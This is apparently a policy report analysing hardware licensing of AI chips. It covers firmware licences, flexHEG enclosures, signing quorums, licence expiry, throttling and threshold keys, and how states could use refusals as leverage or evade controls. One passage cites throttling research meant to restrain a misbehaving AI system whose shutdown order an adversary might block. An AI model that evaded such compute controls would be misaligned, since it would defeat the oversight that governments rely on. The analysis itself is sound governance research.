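Petrie and Aarne also estimate that flexHEG encryption would take about 3% of an H100's computing power for all traffic on the fast links to neighbouring chips, and about 11% for all traffic to its memory. They guess that developers would normally accept an overhead of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of a finished flexHEG, and Ansari notes that the published work does not settle how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through a second processor.

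### How the designs compare

| | Firmware update | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated time to build | 3 months for a demonstration, 6 for a more robust version | Years, since it needs a new chip | 2–4 years if it can be added to existing hardware easily |
| Physical protection | Security features already on the chip | Thousands of separate locks | Sealed enclosure that can disable the chip |
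| What the owner sends out | Device numbers, and proof of used licences if the regulator requires it | A new random number from every block at each renewal | Little or nothing, unless a particular rule requires a report |
| Offline use | Yes, with licences delivered by hand if necessary | Yes, but numbers must go out before licences can come in | Yes, with licences and updates delivered by hand if necessary |

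A chip in any of these designs can check a licence without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says this of hardware licences in general, and suggests delivering them physically to sites that are never online. In practice, the designs differ in which direction the data has to travel. Secure laboratories sometimes use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne suggest using one to bring licences in without any risk of data leaking out by the same route.

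Security blocks won't work with an inward data diode alone, because the authority can't sign a number that it hasn't received. The outgoing numbers are random and encrypted data looks random too, so a guard checking the files could not tell whether somebody had hidden secrets among them. Petrie acknowledges that data centres cut off from the internet may object. In one variant of the design, each block combines its own identity with a running count instead of generating a random number, so an inspector could predict each number.

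Ansari compares the physical protection of the two hardware designs. Security blocks are protected partly by their number, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. FlexHEG is easier to protect because everything important is in one place, but this also creates a single point of failure. Ansari favours the enclosed processor for international agreements. For domestic regulation of cooperative companies, the counters that already record the H100's operations might be a sufficient and cheaper option, though engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner.

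No published design is guaranteed to withstand a government. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and say the cost per chip is hard to estimate. That cost matters more than whether an attack is possible, because a government that unlocks one chip after months of laboratory work has gained very little if it needs 100,000. Petrie's stated aim for the security blocks is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

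Strong protection helps B by preventing a company there from ignoring a refusal that enforces the agreed safety rule, but it also leaves B unable to ignore a refusal that is really about car tariffs.

### What exists and what is on paper

Ansari's survey rates security blocks, flexHEG and on-chip metering as plausible but without working prototypes. It gives a lower rating, speculative, to the idea of several parties jointly authorising a training run. Ansari based the ratings on published work, so they could miss a private project, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are still more independent than the designers' own assessments.

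Several components exist, including the H100 security features that Petrie's firmware would rely on, but it is unclear how much protected memory those chips have left for recording used licences. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

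Engineers have also demonstrated an off switch for an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a joint project with Mithril Security, a start-up. The two organisations ran a model inside a protected area of an Intel processor, as if its owner had leased it to a customer who could not be trusted with a copy. The owner could measure how much the customer used the model and shut it off. But the demonstration used ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and its makers warned that it still needed protection against some hardware attacks. It also controlled only the model, so a customer who lost access could have run something else on the same machine.

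FlexHEG has reached the early prototype stage. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, and said it was not meant to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. This progress is consistent with Ansari's rating, because a device that measures power is still far from a sealed processor that stops an AI chip when its licence expires. A recruitment post by jonathan h says a company called TamperSec is working on the enclosure, though the post is evidence only of what the company intends.

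Proposals for international AI agreements have advanced faster than the engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight of them and found firmware licensing in three and kill switches in four.

Even a finished design would leave many chips unlicensed for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. Firmware could reach chips already sold, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. An owner in another country who feared a cut-off might give up the warranty rather than install the firmware.

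Until licensed chips replace older ones, a country could keep some of the older chips in reserve and continue to run them after being refused a licence. But the reserve would lose value quickly. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development about three to four years after its successor comes out.

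## How many parties can grant a licence and how many can block it

A country that has used up its older chips can keep computing only while it receives new licences. Its safety depends on how many governments must refuse before the licences stop. If State A holds the only key, one refusal is enough. If five states share the signing, the number is between one and five, depending on how many of them must sign each licence.

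### The two numbers always add up to n + 1

If there are n key holders, a chip can be designed to accept a licence only when at least k of them have signed. The counting is the same whether they sign separately or jointly compute a single signature. If r holders refuse, n − r are left to sign, so the licence fails when r is larger than n − k. A *blocking group* is a set of key holders large enough to prevent a licence by refusing to sign, and the smallest one has n − k + 1 members. The smallest group that can grant a licence has k members, so the two sizes always add up to n + 1.

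Engineers use the same count for machines with spare parts. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) describes a system that works as long as at least k of its n components work, so it fails at the (n − k + 1)th component failure. A pumping station that needs two of its four pumps keeps running after two fail and stops when a third fails.

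| Rule | Signatures that grant a licence | Refusals that block it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The last row applies the two-thirds rule from Petrie's 2024 paper to nine regulators. Petrie added that the choice depends on which organisations regulate the use of AI chips, so it is not just technical.

A late signature also counts as a refusal. The open questions Ansari lists about shared control of training runs include how to handle signatories who don't respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay their approval would add.

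Since the sum is fixed, a designer can raise both numbers only by adding key holders. To require at least four states to grant a licence and at least four to block one, a designer needs seven holders.

### What a 5% chance of refusal does

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of refusing in any month, independently of the others. The 5% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how strongly the quorum matters. The chance that exactly r of the five refuse is C(5, r) × 0.05<sup>r</sup> × 0.95<sup>5 − r</sup>, where C(5, r) is the number of ways to pick r holders out of five. The chance that a renewal fails is the sum of these chances for every r from the blocking number to five.

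If each holder independently has a 5% chance of refusing to sign, renewal under 5 of 5 fails about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>), because everyone has to sign. Under 3 of 5, renewal fails only if at least three holders refuse, which has a 0.12% chance. Under 1 of 5, it fails only if all five refuse, which has a 0.00003% chance (0.05<sup>5</sup>). With monthly licences, the chance of at least one failed renewal in a year would be about 95% under 5 of 5 and 1.4% under 3 of 5.

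The order of the rules is reversed for stolen keys, because a thief needs k keys to sign licences. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the percentages are the same but with the rules swapped.

| Rule | Chance that a renewal fails | Chance that a thief can sign licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

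The 6 of 9 rule does better than 3 of 5 in both columns because it has four more key holders, all assumed to be independent.

Petrie recommended a quorum in 2025 as a defence against key theft. But a high quorum makes it easier to cut chips off from their licences by destroying keys or disrupting the network. Under a 5-of-5 quorum, destroying every copy of one holder's key would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie's other defences against theft don't add this risk. Holders can keep their keys in certified secure hardware, and the authority can use different keys for different batches of chips, so one theft exposes only one batch. A designer who takes these precautions has less reason to require many signatures.

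Raising the number of states needed to block a licence protects State B from extortion but also makes the safety rule harder to enforce. If somebody in B trains a forbidden model, the other states need a blocking group to stop the chips. A group of the same size could also threaten to stop them to extort a tariff cut from B.

### Honest mistakes and the power to refuse

Renewals can fail even if nobody wants anything from B. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups whose members all want the common good but judge it imperfectly. If each of N members has probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and any one of them can take it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. In one of the paper's examples, a lone decision-maker would go wrong about 16% of the time, and a group of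 four about half the time.

Bostrom and colleagues note that actions any member can block are formally equivalent to actions any member can take alone, "with merely the sign reversed". Under 1 of 5, where one government's approval is enough, some well-meaning government is too likely to license a dangerous project. Under 5 of 5, where all must approve, some well-meaning government is too likely to refuse a harmless one. Their example of blocking is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests and others may reflect an honest judgement about the common good, but governments often defend their vetoes by invoking the common good, which makes the two hard to tell apart. B would have the same trouble interpreting a refused licence.

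One remedy in their paper is for each member to demand stronger evidence than it would if deciding alone. A government with a veto over licences would then refuse only if it still thought refusal was right after considering that everyone else wanted to sign. This could reduce honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a government from refusing to sign to get something.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed the shared start switch, says that requiring several signatures could spread power by preventing anyone from acting alone, or could "concentrate enormous power" in every party with a veto. Its comparison with the permissive action link, the shared lock on a nuclear weapon, suits a new training run better than a licence renewal, because one officer's refusal leaves the weapon where it is, while one government's refusal to renew B's licences takes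 away computers that B's hospitals and banks were already using.

Adding key holders also makes confidentiality harder to protect, because each one that judges a training run for itself has to see enough detail to assess the risk. Some of that detail may be commercially or personally sensitive.

### Allied states do not refuse independently

The percentages above assume that each holder decides independently. Torrado notes that components of one system often share an environment, a load or a cause of failure, and governments are linked in similar ways. Allies exchange intelligence, so one mistaken warning can reach all of them. They may also have promised to support each other's sanctions. If A refuses B's licences and asks C and D to do the same, C and D may agree because they depend on A for their defence.

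In the extreme case, A, C and D always act together, with a 5% chance that all three refuse, while the other two holders decide independently. Under 3 of 5, the alliance can block renewal by itself, so renewal fails 5% of the time, about 43 times as often as with independent holders. Under 1 of 5, the failure rate rises 400-fold, though only to 0.0125%. Under 5 of 5, it falls from 23% to 14%, because three separate chances of a refusal have become one. In Torrado's mathematics, dependence can make a system more or less reliable, and the effect varies with k.

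The three allies can also grant licences without anyone else, so the 3 of 5 rule leaves B in much the same position as when A held the only key. The theft figures are less reliable if the allies all buy their secure hardware from one supplier, since a single flaw could expose three keys.

The dependence would be difficult to measure. Torrado shows that the way three or more components behave together can change a system's reliability, even when the relationship between every pair stays the same. A record of how often each pair of governments votes together would therefore not be enough to calculate the risk.

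Dividing one state's key among its ministry, regulator and courts does not help much either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but predicts that the state would make them vote as a bloc.

The quorum also changes how tempting it is to refuse. Under 5 of 5, A can stop B's chips by refusing alone, so it can credibly threaten to do so in a dispute over car tariffs. Under 3 of 5, A has to recruit two partners, who may want a share of whatever B concedes or may warn B instead. That is a real obstacle for a state without close allies among the key holders, but a small one for A, whose allies C and D also hold keys.

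### One state, most states or all of them

Petrie and colleagues mention that a flexHEG licence could need to be signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority of them, or by all of them.

*International Security Applications* suggests letting any one major state license a chip as a protection against abuse. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for chips that run only in permitted places. Such a chip could trust location servers in several states, so that no single state could disable it by manipulating its own servers.

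But if B is one of the major states, it can license its own chips. The other four could not stop those chips even if B's largest company were openly training a forbidden model. The rule would then restrain only private owners and states without a key, and only if no key holder wanted to help them.

A rule that accepts any one signature also conflicts with another use of licences in the same flexHEG report. A government might claim to have lost some chips while secretly running them. Knowing that nobody was licensing the missing chips could reassure the other states, but under this rule the suspected government could sign the licences itself.

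A majority rule avoids this. With five holders, B would need two others to sign with it, so its chips would stop only if three of the other four refused. Whether that protects B depends on the alliances among those four.

If a licence requires every signature, any one state can stop every other state's chips. *International Security Applications* mentions an argument for accepting this: advanced AI could affect everyone, so perhaps its development should need the consent of all the major parties. The argument is more persuasive if the veto covers only chips used for AI research and development, while chips that run finished systems keep working under baseline rules. B's banks would then be much less exposed to a veto, but its AI company would still depend on every key holder.

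### A few vetoes or many weighted votes

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has the fullest published discussion of quorums, though it covers changes to flexHEG rules rather than individual licences. It concentrates on an arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change. The argument for requiring unanimity is that a rule would pass only if there was real international agreement about a risk, and not because one group wanted to promote its politics.

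One drawback is that the state least worried about AI decides how cautious the whole system is. A larger group is more likely to include a member that is very relaxed about AI, and it takes longer to agree. Smaller states might see little reason to join an arrangement run by the large ones, so the flexHEG report suggests they could share one key as a bloc.

The alternative is to give states different numbers of votes and require k of the n votes for a change. A multinational company with enough leverage might even negotiate a vote for itself. A major state would risk the others outvoting it and, for example, slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. They might do this over a political quarrel, or to make the leading AI developer share its technology.

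To be safe from this, a state needs enough votes to block changes alone. *International Security Applications* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs seven of ten votes, the other seven can pass it over the objection of a state with three. The state needs four votes, or n − k + 1.

The correct count also limits how many states can have a veto. With 100 votes and a two-thirds threshold of 67, blocking takes 34 votes, so at most two states can each have a veto. Giving five states a veto would require a threshold of at least 81, and at 81 each of the five would need 20 votes, leaving none for anyone else. A weighted system that satisfies several great powers therefore ends up close to the small group of vetoing states it was meant to replace. The flexHEG report expects major states to push for this, but also sees a case for letting a large majority overrule one state,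 as a check on concentrated power. States might accept that if they didn't know which of them would be overruled.

Vetoes are more dangerous for licences than for rules, because a vetoed licence has no older version to fall back on. If a state vetoes a new rule, the old one can stay in force, provided the chips don't need the new version to keep running. But FlexHEG rules expire, so the design needs some way to extend them during a dispute.

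Three rival blocs are the hardest case for any of these rules. Each bloc can license itself if one signature is enough, and can block the other two if all three are required. The remaining option is to require two of the three signatures, but then any two blocs can make demands of the third by threatening to refuse it a licence. *International Security Applications* notes that some would welcome this leverage as a way to get a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

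### Giving the host state its own key

All these rules distinguish key holders only by their number of votes. Two other arrangements might seem to escape the arithmetic by distinguishing key holders in other ways or by changing what happens when nobody acts. The analysis of both is original to this report.

In one arrangement, a licence needs signatures from the state where the chip is located and any one other key holder. For a chip in B, that means B and one of A, C, D or E. A's refusal blocks the licence only if C, D and E also refuse. If each of these four has an independent 5% chance of refusing, all four will refuse about 0.0006% of the time.

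But B gets the same protection from an ordinary 2 of 5 rule, because it will always sign for its own chips and so needs only one partner. The special key also gives B a veto over the chips on its territory and helps against theft. A thief would need B's key and one other, which has a 0.9% chance of happening, compared with 2.3% for stealing any two keys under the 2 of 5 rule.

The weakness is in enforcement. If B's government supports a forbidden training run, it needs only one of the four outside key holders to keep the chips running, and any of them could sell its signature. Requiring two outside signatures would make such a run harder to protect, but it would also let three outsiders, rather than all four, coerce B by withholding their signatures. The numbers of outsiders needed to grant and to block a licence add up to five in either case, so the same trade-off remains within this smaller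 group.

Under the host's veto, a company in D that rents chips in B could lose access to them if B's government refused to sign. B's government already has that power, since it can cut the electricity or send the police to the data centre. Each chip would also need a reliable way to establish which state is its host, and somebody would have to approve the change when an owner moved it across a border.

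### Machines that sign unless told to stop

The other arrangement reverses the default. Each of the five states hosts a sealed machine that has its own signing key and automatically licenses every registered chip. A chip needs a signature from only one machine. The machines stop licensing a chip only if four of the five governments sign an order to stop.

A government can then no longer stop B's chips by doing nothing, and A can't pass off a refusal as a technical delay. To threaten B with a stop order, A has to persuade three other governments to sign a document that names B's chips. Ansari reports that designers have proposed requiring several jurisdictions to agree before a chip is disabled, but have not worked out the details.

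B could let licences out of its own machine while blocking incoming stop orders, so its chips would keep running after the other four governments had agreed to stop them. The same problem rules out sending a "stop" message to the chips themselves.

Requiring signatures from three of the five machines would prevent this, since B's machine could no longer license anything alone. But any three host governments could stop the chips by unplugging their machines, without a formal order. The machines would then be the key holders, and the number needed to grant a licence and the number needed to block one would again add up to six. Alternatively, each machine could wait for regular signed proof that no stop order exists, but whoever signs that proof could block licences by refusing to sign.

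Unplugging a machine at least affects its host too, because a machine that is off can't sign for anyone. To block only B, the hosts would have to recognise and discard requests from B's chips. Encrypting requests to hide the chip's identity from the host would make that harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous messages for location checks, but warn that an authority could ignore any message that does not identify its sender.

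Every government would also have to trust the machines. An unnoticed flaw could let a machine sign licences for unregistered chips, and anyone able to change the software could change the default. Under ordinary licensing, a thief with enough keys can run chips without permission, but here a thief with four of the governments' keys could order the machines to stop issuing licences altogether.

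## What happens to the chips when the key holders disagree

The quorum determines how many refusals stop the chips, and the expiry date determines how soon. Under flexHEG, every chip runs the same signed rules and locks down when they expire. If talks on the next set of rules stall, the key holders face a deadline that applies to everyone's chips, including those of the state that is holding out.

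### A three-month timeline

Suppose five states, A to E, each hold one key, and new rules need all five signatures. On 1 January they sign rules that last three months. In February they start discussing lowering the limit on the size of training runs. By 20 March four of them are ready to sign, but A says it will sign only if B cuts its tariff on A's cars.

No chips stop that day, because the January rules have twelve days left. What happens next depends on the safeguard the designers chose. The table assumes that each extension also lasts three months.

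| Safeguard | On 1 April | On 1 July, if A still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every chip stops, including A's | Every chip is still off |
| Any one state can extend the old rules | B signs an extension, and chips that load it keep running | B signs another |
| Any three states can extend the old rules | Chips keep running if two other states sign with B | Three states have to sign again |
| Baseline rules | Small clusters and pre-approved work continue, and large training runs stop | No change |
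| Slowing instead of stopping | Every chip runs at a fraction of its speed | No change |
| Rules that may only be loosened | Nothing expires, and the January rules stay in force | No change |
| Fixed-term commitments | Chips keep running, with no agreed limits | No change |

With no safeguard, A turns off its own chips along with B's. A's threat to do this is believable only if A would suffer less than B, perhaps because it has kept a large stock of older chips that need no licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which a state has found a way around the locks on its own chips. If that state refused to sign anything, its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

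Operating licences that name individual chips would let key holder A refuse to sign licences for key holder B's chips while still signing the others. But if every licence needed all five key holders' signatures, B could respond by refusing to sign licences for A's chips.

Some disputes need not get this far. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than rewriting the rules. If three signatures had been enough to lower the training limit, the other four states could have lowered it without A, though the rules as a whole would still have needed renewing by 1 April.

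### Extending the old rules

Under the basic scheme in *International Security Applications*, changing the rules requires every key holder's signature, but extending the current rules requires signatures from only some of the holders, such as a majority. If talks fail, the old rules continue. A can still block a lower training limit, but it can no longer switch off the chips by itself.

It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, B can always keep its chips running, but it can also cheat. Suppose all five states sign stricter rules in March. B installs them almost everywhere, but leaves out one data centre and privately signs an extension of the January rules for it. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist, so they keep running under the looser limit, three months at a time, while B's rivals obey the new one. Other states could ask for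 attestations of each chip's version, but B might say it had lost those chips in transit.

If an extension needs three signatures, B can't cheat without two accomplices. But A then needs only two allies to restore the threat of a shutdown.

Allies A, C and D could even sign an extension in secret and load it only onto their own chips, so that B's and E's chips stopped on 1 April while theirs kept running. But an extension of common rules isn't tied to particular chips, so one copy leaked from any data centre in A, C or D could restart every chip in B. B would therefore be safer if chips accepted only extensions of this kind and rejected any that listed particular chips or countries.

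One possible compromise is to make the length of an extension depend on how many states sign it. An extension with three signatures might last three months and one with a single signature two weeks, and each state could sign a short extension only once for each version of the rules. If A, C and D all refused, B and E could still keep everyone's chips running for another four weeks. A secret extension by B alone would allow only two weeks of cheating. This would reduce both problems without removing either, and each chip would need a tamper-proof record of which states had already signed a short extension.

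### Computing that nobody can switch off

Baseline rules would limit the damage when no extension arrives. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing that a chip might always permit, one of which is work on a small cluster. The chips' second processors would confirm how many chips are connected, and that the cluster's link to the outside is too slow for it to be part of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues reason that malicious users could get that much unrestricted computing power elsewhere.

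The other kind is work that an authority has approved in advance by signing it. This might be a particular AI model running with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. If the authority approved most popular models, most chips that only run finished models would need no operating licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models.

According to *International Security Applications*, a baseline that allowed most uses other than research and development could make extensions unnecessary. It might also persuade states to give up their veto over new rules, since a state that disliked a rule could fall back on the baseline. However, major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

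According to the same report, baseline rules are too difficult for the first flexHEG chips. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much to allow, because a generous baseline leaves the licence authority unable to stop dangerous work, while a strict one gives B little protection. Somebody also has to approve the safe workloads, and a state that could approve its own would be exempt from the common rules.

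The baseline is valuable because the licence authority could not change it without the owner's cooperation, but the authority would also need that cooperation to correct a mistake. If it could force chips to replace a faulty baseline with a better one, it could also force them to accept one that allowed nothing. The same applies if a model the authority approved as safe turns out a year later to be useful for building weapons.

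Technical progress could also make a sound baseline unsafe. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, many small clusters that each satisfied the baseline could together train a large model, and nobody could tighten the limit on chips already in use.

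### Rules that only loosen, and commitments that lapse

Another way to protect B is to promise that future rules will not be worse for it than the present ones. A general promise of this kind is hard to put into firmware, because a chip cannot check whether a new rule disadvantages a particular state. A promise that rules will only become more permissive is easier. *International Security Applications* points out that designers could keep it simply by making updates optional. Owners would install an update only if it let them do more, and the old rules would never expire.

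But the key holders could not add a restriction if evidence emerged that a certain kind of training was dangerous, or force owners to fix a security flaw in the original rules. This arrangement makes most sense if the first rules are very strict. The flexHEG report describes a scenario in which a major AI accident convinces governments that the risks are real but leaves them unsure how large they are. New chips might at first forbid every workload above a moderate size, and the key holders would then add exceptions for work they had come to consider safe. The first such chips would go to data centres that run approved models, and research would move to them gradually as the rules loosened.

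A would still have some leverage. It could no longer stop anything B was already doing, but B would need A's signature for each new exception. If the initial rules were strict enough, A could demand a lot in return for its signature.

Petrie and colleagues also describe *binding commitments*, in which each state would lock its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period. The state could not undo the lock, and other states could verify it. When the period ended, the restrictions would lapse and the chips would keep running. A would have no signature to withhold from B. It could only free its own chips from the limit on 1 April, and B would presumably do the same.

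Under this arrangement, if negotiations failed, the states would keep their computers but lose their safety rule. They could promise to renew their commitments some time before the old ones expired, so that a missed renewal served as a warning. They could also take turns committing a batch of chips at a time, so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. But once the commitments lapsed, each state would have a great deal of unrestricted computing power ready for the work it had agreed to avoid. *International Security Applications* warns of the same danger if an agreement that relies only on monitoring collapses.

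### Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

NVIDIA already uses a gradual penalty in its virtual GPU software, which lets virtual machines share a processor. A machine without a paid licence starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, the company's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. The restrictions end when the machine gets a licence, according to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. NVIDIA uses this penalty to enforce payment, so the example provides little evidence of how well a similar one would work against a hostile government.

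*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study, explored ways to slow AI work by changing the chip's own circuits. It used a simulated A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of the memory system one at a time. A language model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. Shrinking the L2 cache, a data store shared by the whole chip, to an eighth of its size slowed the reading by 80% and barely affected the writing. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut the writing speed by 80% and barely affected the reading.

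Each control needed at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on such a chip. The slowest control the researchers timed took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. The paper gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds.

The controls were also selective. Most of the six other programs tested, including scientific and graphics workloads, slowed far less than the language model. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. A selective slowdown might therefore let B's universities continue their simulations while its AI company lost most of its computing speed.

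The tests were all run in simulation and covered running language models, not training them. The researchers were also trying to restrain a misbehaving AI system, not an owner without a licence. In one version of their proposal, the slowdown begins when a trusted authority sends a signed order, and they acknowledge that an adversary may try to block that order. A licensing scheme would have to slow the chip by default when its licence expired.

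With an 80% cut, B's 100,000 chips would do the work of 20,000. A training run with three months left would take fifteen months, while the banks might manage by putting their most urgent work first. But a milder penalty is easier to use. A government that would hesitate to shut down B's hospitals might be willing to take away a tenth of B's computing power, and then another tenth a month later. B's allies might not consider either step worth a dispute.

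### A day of warning is also a day of delay

If licences last L days and the authority renews them every r days, a refusal takes effect between L − r and L days after the decision. With 90-day licences renewed every 30 days, B has at least 60 days to negotiate, find other chips or move urgent work. With seven-day licences renewed daily, it has at least six days.

The same delay applies when the refusal is justified. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run in B, 90-day licences could let it continue for another three months, long enough for some runs to finish, while seven-day licences would end it within a week. No choice of L and r can both give B two months' warning of blackmail and stop a forbidden run on the same chips within days.

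Safety arguments favour short lifetimes. Petrie wanted regulators to be able to delay licences for many owners at once if somebody found very dangerous abilities in a frontier model. For flexHEG rules, *International Security Applications* suggests lifetimes of perhaps one month at first, so that engineers can correct early faults quickly. Lifetimes could grow as the firmware became more stable and shrink again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Lifetimes would then be shortest when losing access to chips might harm B the most.

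Long lifetimes also let a state cheat without a secret extension. It can delay installing new rules until the old ones expire. Until then, if its rivals have installed the new rules promptly and their chips will not accept an older version, it is the only state that can break the new limit.

An early renewal deadline would help B. If the January agreement had required new rules or an extension by 1 February, A would have had to reveal its refusal two months before the chips stopped. Under the original timetable, A could agree to everything in March and then raise the car tariff on the last day.

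The authority could also vary how long licenses last, for example a week for large training clusters and three months for small clusters that run a bank's finished models. B's economy would then get much more warning of a shutoff than the work most likely to break the safety rule. This works only if chips can prove what kind of cluster they belong to, which flexHEG is supposed to make possible.

Mixing licence lifetimes within one chip has no such benefit. Petrie suggests daily licences for some security blocks and monthly licences for the blocks without cryptography, but the chip fails once enough of the blocks with daily licences stop, even if the monthly licences are still valid.

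### Stored licences: evasion or insurance

An owner can save licences to keep its chips running for a while after the key holders stop issuing new ones. Petrie's 2024 firmware design allows this but also treats it as a possible attack. An owner with eight unused weekly licences for each chip has about eight weeks to finish a forbidden training run or to resist a demand about car tariffs.

Licences that count clock cycles can be stretched further. B could run a third of its chips and keep the rest switched off with their unused licences in storage, then move the work to the next third when the first third's licences ran out. Eight weeks of licences would then last about 24 weeks at a third of the usual computing power, which might be enough for hospitals and banks. Licences that expire on a fixed date can't be stretched this way, because they run out whether or not the chip is working.

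If the regulator demanded attestations of used licences, as Petrie suggests, it would remove both the company's means of evasion and B's insurance. The parties could instead agree on a permitted reserve, say 30 days of licences per chip, and check that nobody exceeded it. This reserve would add 30 days to both the warning and the delay, as longer licences would, but B would already hold it before any dispute began.

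### Power cuts and lost connections

Owners cannot keep a reserve of licences in Petrie's 2025 design, because each licence fits only one random number. A block that stays switched on can build up its usage allowance, but it loses the whole allowance whenever the chip loses power.

Suppose A holds the only key and stops signing when B's chips have 30 days of allowance left. The next morning, a storm cuts the power to one data centre. When the power returns, every block restarts with no allowance and a new number, which A doesn't sign, so the data centre is out of action 29 days early. Anyone able to cut the power could therefore shut down a data centre immediately, without waiting for its allowance to run out.

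Routine restarts would have the same effect more slowly. If 1% of the running chips restarted each day (an invented figure), about 26% would have stopped before using up their allowance by the end of the 30 days. A large training run that needed all the chips would be disrupted much sooner.

Backup batteries would help with short power cuts, but not with maintenance or crashes. For the variant that uses a running count instead of random numbers, Petrie estimates that 2,000 one-way memory bits per block would be enough for daily licences over five years. Daily renewals alone would use about 1,825 of them, leaving roughly 175 for restarts, or 35 a year, and the block would still need a new licence after each restart.

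NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, by contrast, start at full capability even without a licence. That helps an honest customer after a power cut, but a dishonest one could presumably avoid the penalties by restarting every 20 minutes. A licensed AI chip might instead allow a few emergency starts of one day each and blow a fuse to record each one. Ten such starts would give B up to ten days to restore its licences, but they would give a company breaking the rules the same extra time.

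The chips also cannot distinguish a broken connection from a refusal. How serious an outage is depends on what data has to be moved. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each, a courier would have to take 16 gigabytes of random numbers to the authority and bring back about 64 gigabytes of signatures, at 64 bytes each. Both would fit on a memory stick, but the courier would have to return before the allowance ran out, and another power cut during the trip would make the signatures useless.

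An extension of flexHEG rules is much easier to deliver because it is one small file, identical for every chip. NVIDIA has a commercial equivalent in its virtual GPU software, which since version 15.0 has let machines without a network connection read their licence from a local file. If the key holders published each extension as soon as they signed it, A could not keep it from B by cutting a cable. If the outage instead cut off some key holders from the others, a three-signature rule would still allow an extension with two of the five states out of contact.

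## How signing keys are shared, replaced and withdrawn

The group of states that signs licences will change over time. A government may lose its key, leave the agreement or start signing licences for a forbidden training run. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose governing AI agents through licensed computing power, and treat whoever holds the licence signing key as the governing authority. If they are right, the power to replace key holders matters more than the power to sign any one licence.

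### Separate signatures or one shared key

The simplest way to require several signers is to give each holder their own private key and have the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this, in which the chip stores a list of signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the chip ignores signatures from anyone who is not on the list or has already been counted, and checks the rest. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

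The alternative is a *threshold signature*. Each holder has a share of a single private key, and any k holders can use their shares to produce one signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method in enough detail for engineers to build it.

The shares come from a technique called secret sharing, which uses a straight line when two signers are enough. Suppose the private key is 7, and any two of five states should be able to use it together. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. Each state gets the line's height at a different nonzero x.

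| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

Any two points determine the line. Between A and C the height rises by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3, and the secret, one step back from A's 10, is 7. A alone has only one point, and for every possible secret there is a line through that point. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three states, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

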